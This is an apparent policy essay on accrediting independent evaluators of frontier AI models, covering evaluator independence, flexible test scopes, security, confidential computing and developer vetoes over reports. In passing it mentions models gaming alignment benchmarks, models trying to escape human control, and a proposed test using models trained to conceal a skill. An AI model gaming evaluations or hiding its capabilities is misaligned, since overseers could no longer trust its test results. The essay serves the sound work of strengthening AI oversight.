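OpenAI's agreements mostly cover alignment and safeguards, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Their terms could still work for dangerous capability evaluations, where the evidence is at least as sensitive.

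### The case for accrediting frontier evaluators

Readers who cannot see the evidence behind a report need another reason to believe it. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise and independence, two of the usual requirements for accreditation, but Anthropic itself currently decides whether an evaluator has them. A separate accreditation body could check an evaluator's staff, methods and finances, including any money it receives from the companies it evaluates.

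Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Accreditation would not solve this problem if evaluators kept their evidence secret, and a certificate might make developers less willing to show their own. An accreditation scheme should therefore require evaluators to report their access, methods and redactions, as METR and Transluce already plan to do.

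### Methods that change within months

Cotra also objects that the science is too young. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that a model has learned to game them. She therefore thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

Tests become obsolete even where evaluators know what to measure. Axios reports that many frontier models score highly on routine cyber tests. The head of the testing company EquiStamp said that a harder version of one test would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. If an accreditation body approved a fixed list of tests, much of it could be useless before a 12-month accreditation expired.

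The usual reply is to accredit organisations and their procedures. Traditional laboratories can already obtain a flexible scope, which lets them change methods within a defined field if they validate each new one. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* similarly favours standardising good practice, with evaluators reporting which system they tested, its tools, how they elicited its capabilities, the resources they used and how they checked the results. METR has already used the same process at several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

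Accrediting testers would work better for cyberattack evaluations than for loss-of-control evaluations. An evaluator can check whether a model broke into a test network, but a loss-of-control test may measure the wrong thing, and good procedures would not fix that.

An accreditation body could also test the evaluators themselves. Suppose it prepared ten models, trained some of them to conceal a harmless skill, such as solving a rare kind of puzzle, and asked applicants to identify which ones had it. An applicant who guessed at random would get at least eight right with a probability of:

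(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5%

A pass mark of eight would therefore exclude most guessers. The exercise would measure skill at elicitation, which evaluators need whichever test they use. But someone who can find a concealed puzzle skill may not know which biology tasks matter, so specialists would also need to check biology evaluators.

### Hazardous content and security

An accreditation body could also use harmless skills to assess an evaluator's elicitation without seeing any dangerous tasks. But some of its assessors would need to see a biology test to judge whether it was valid. They could work at the evaluator's office and publish only their conclusions, as embedded evaluators do at frontier companies. They would need clearance for classified tests.

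Evaluators would also have to protect what developers show them. METR (2026) described two security incidents from the spring. In one, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Security is more important for frontier evaluators than for most firms that test chatbots, and an accreditation body could make it a condition of accreditation.

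Technology can reduce how much testers and developers have to show each other. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving AVERI and a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The pilot used confidential computing, in which a protected part of a computer runs the test and produces a signed record of the software it used. This was estimated to add less than 5% to computing costs, and the main expense was legal agreements and code review. The method reduced the need to trust Google but didn't remove it, because some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection and Google's services signed and verified the record.

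### Too few evaluators

METR has teams or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. A strict accreditation scheme might approve only METR and a handful of others, making it harder for new evaluators to enter the field. The assessors would also have to come from the same small group of experts, and some would be judging former colleagues or competitors.

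Singapore's practice of accrediting firms for particular kinds of testing would help. A group of virologists could qualify to test whether a model helps with biological weapons without having to show that they can run a cyber evaluation. The field could also grow from firms that now test products. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents on the day AI TAP started. The kit covers whether an agent kept to its permissions and whether its safeguards worked. A firm that learned to find unauthorised actions in a bank agent's logs would have some of the skills needed to examine a frontier developer's agents.

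Singapore's financial criteria would suit these evaluators less well. A nonprofit that accepts no money from developers is more independent, but it may depend on a few donors and find it harder to show it can stay in business. An accreditation body could accept several years of grants as evidence, or governments could pay evaluators through a common fund.

### Dependence on developers' goodwill

Accreditation would not give an evaluator the right to access a model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not be invited back. Banks also choose who tests their chatbots, but an outsider can try a bank's public chatbot without permission. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine a model that OpenAI uses only internally unless the company agrees.

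Accreditation could improve evaluators' bargaining position if it came with minimum terms. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, already sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to report on the conditions at OpenAI. An accreditation body could go further and forbid accredited evaluators from letting developers veto their reports. An evaluator that refuses a veto on its own risks losing the work to a less demanding competitor, but a developer could not avoid a rule that bound all evaluators.

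The rule would have little effect if developers could use unaccredited evaluators. Governments could prevent that by making accreditation part of the definition of a qualified evaluator, for instance in the EU's Code. A developer could still turn down a particular evaluator, but could no longer hold out for one that would accept a veto.
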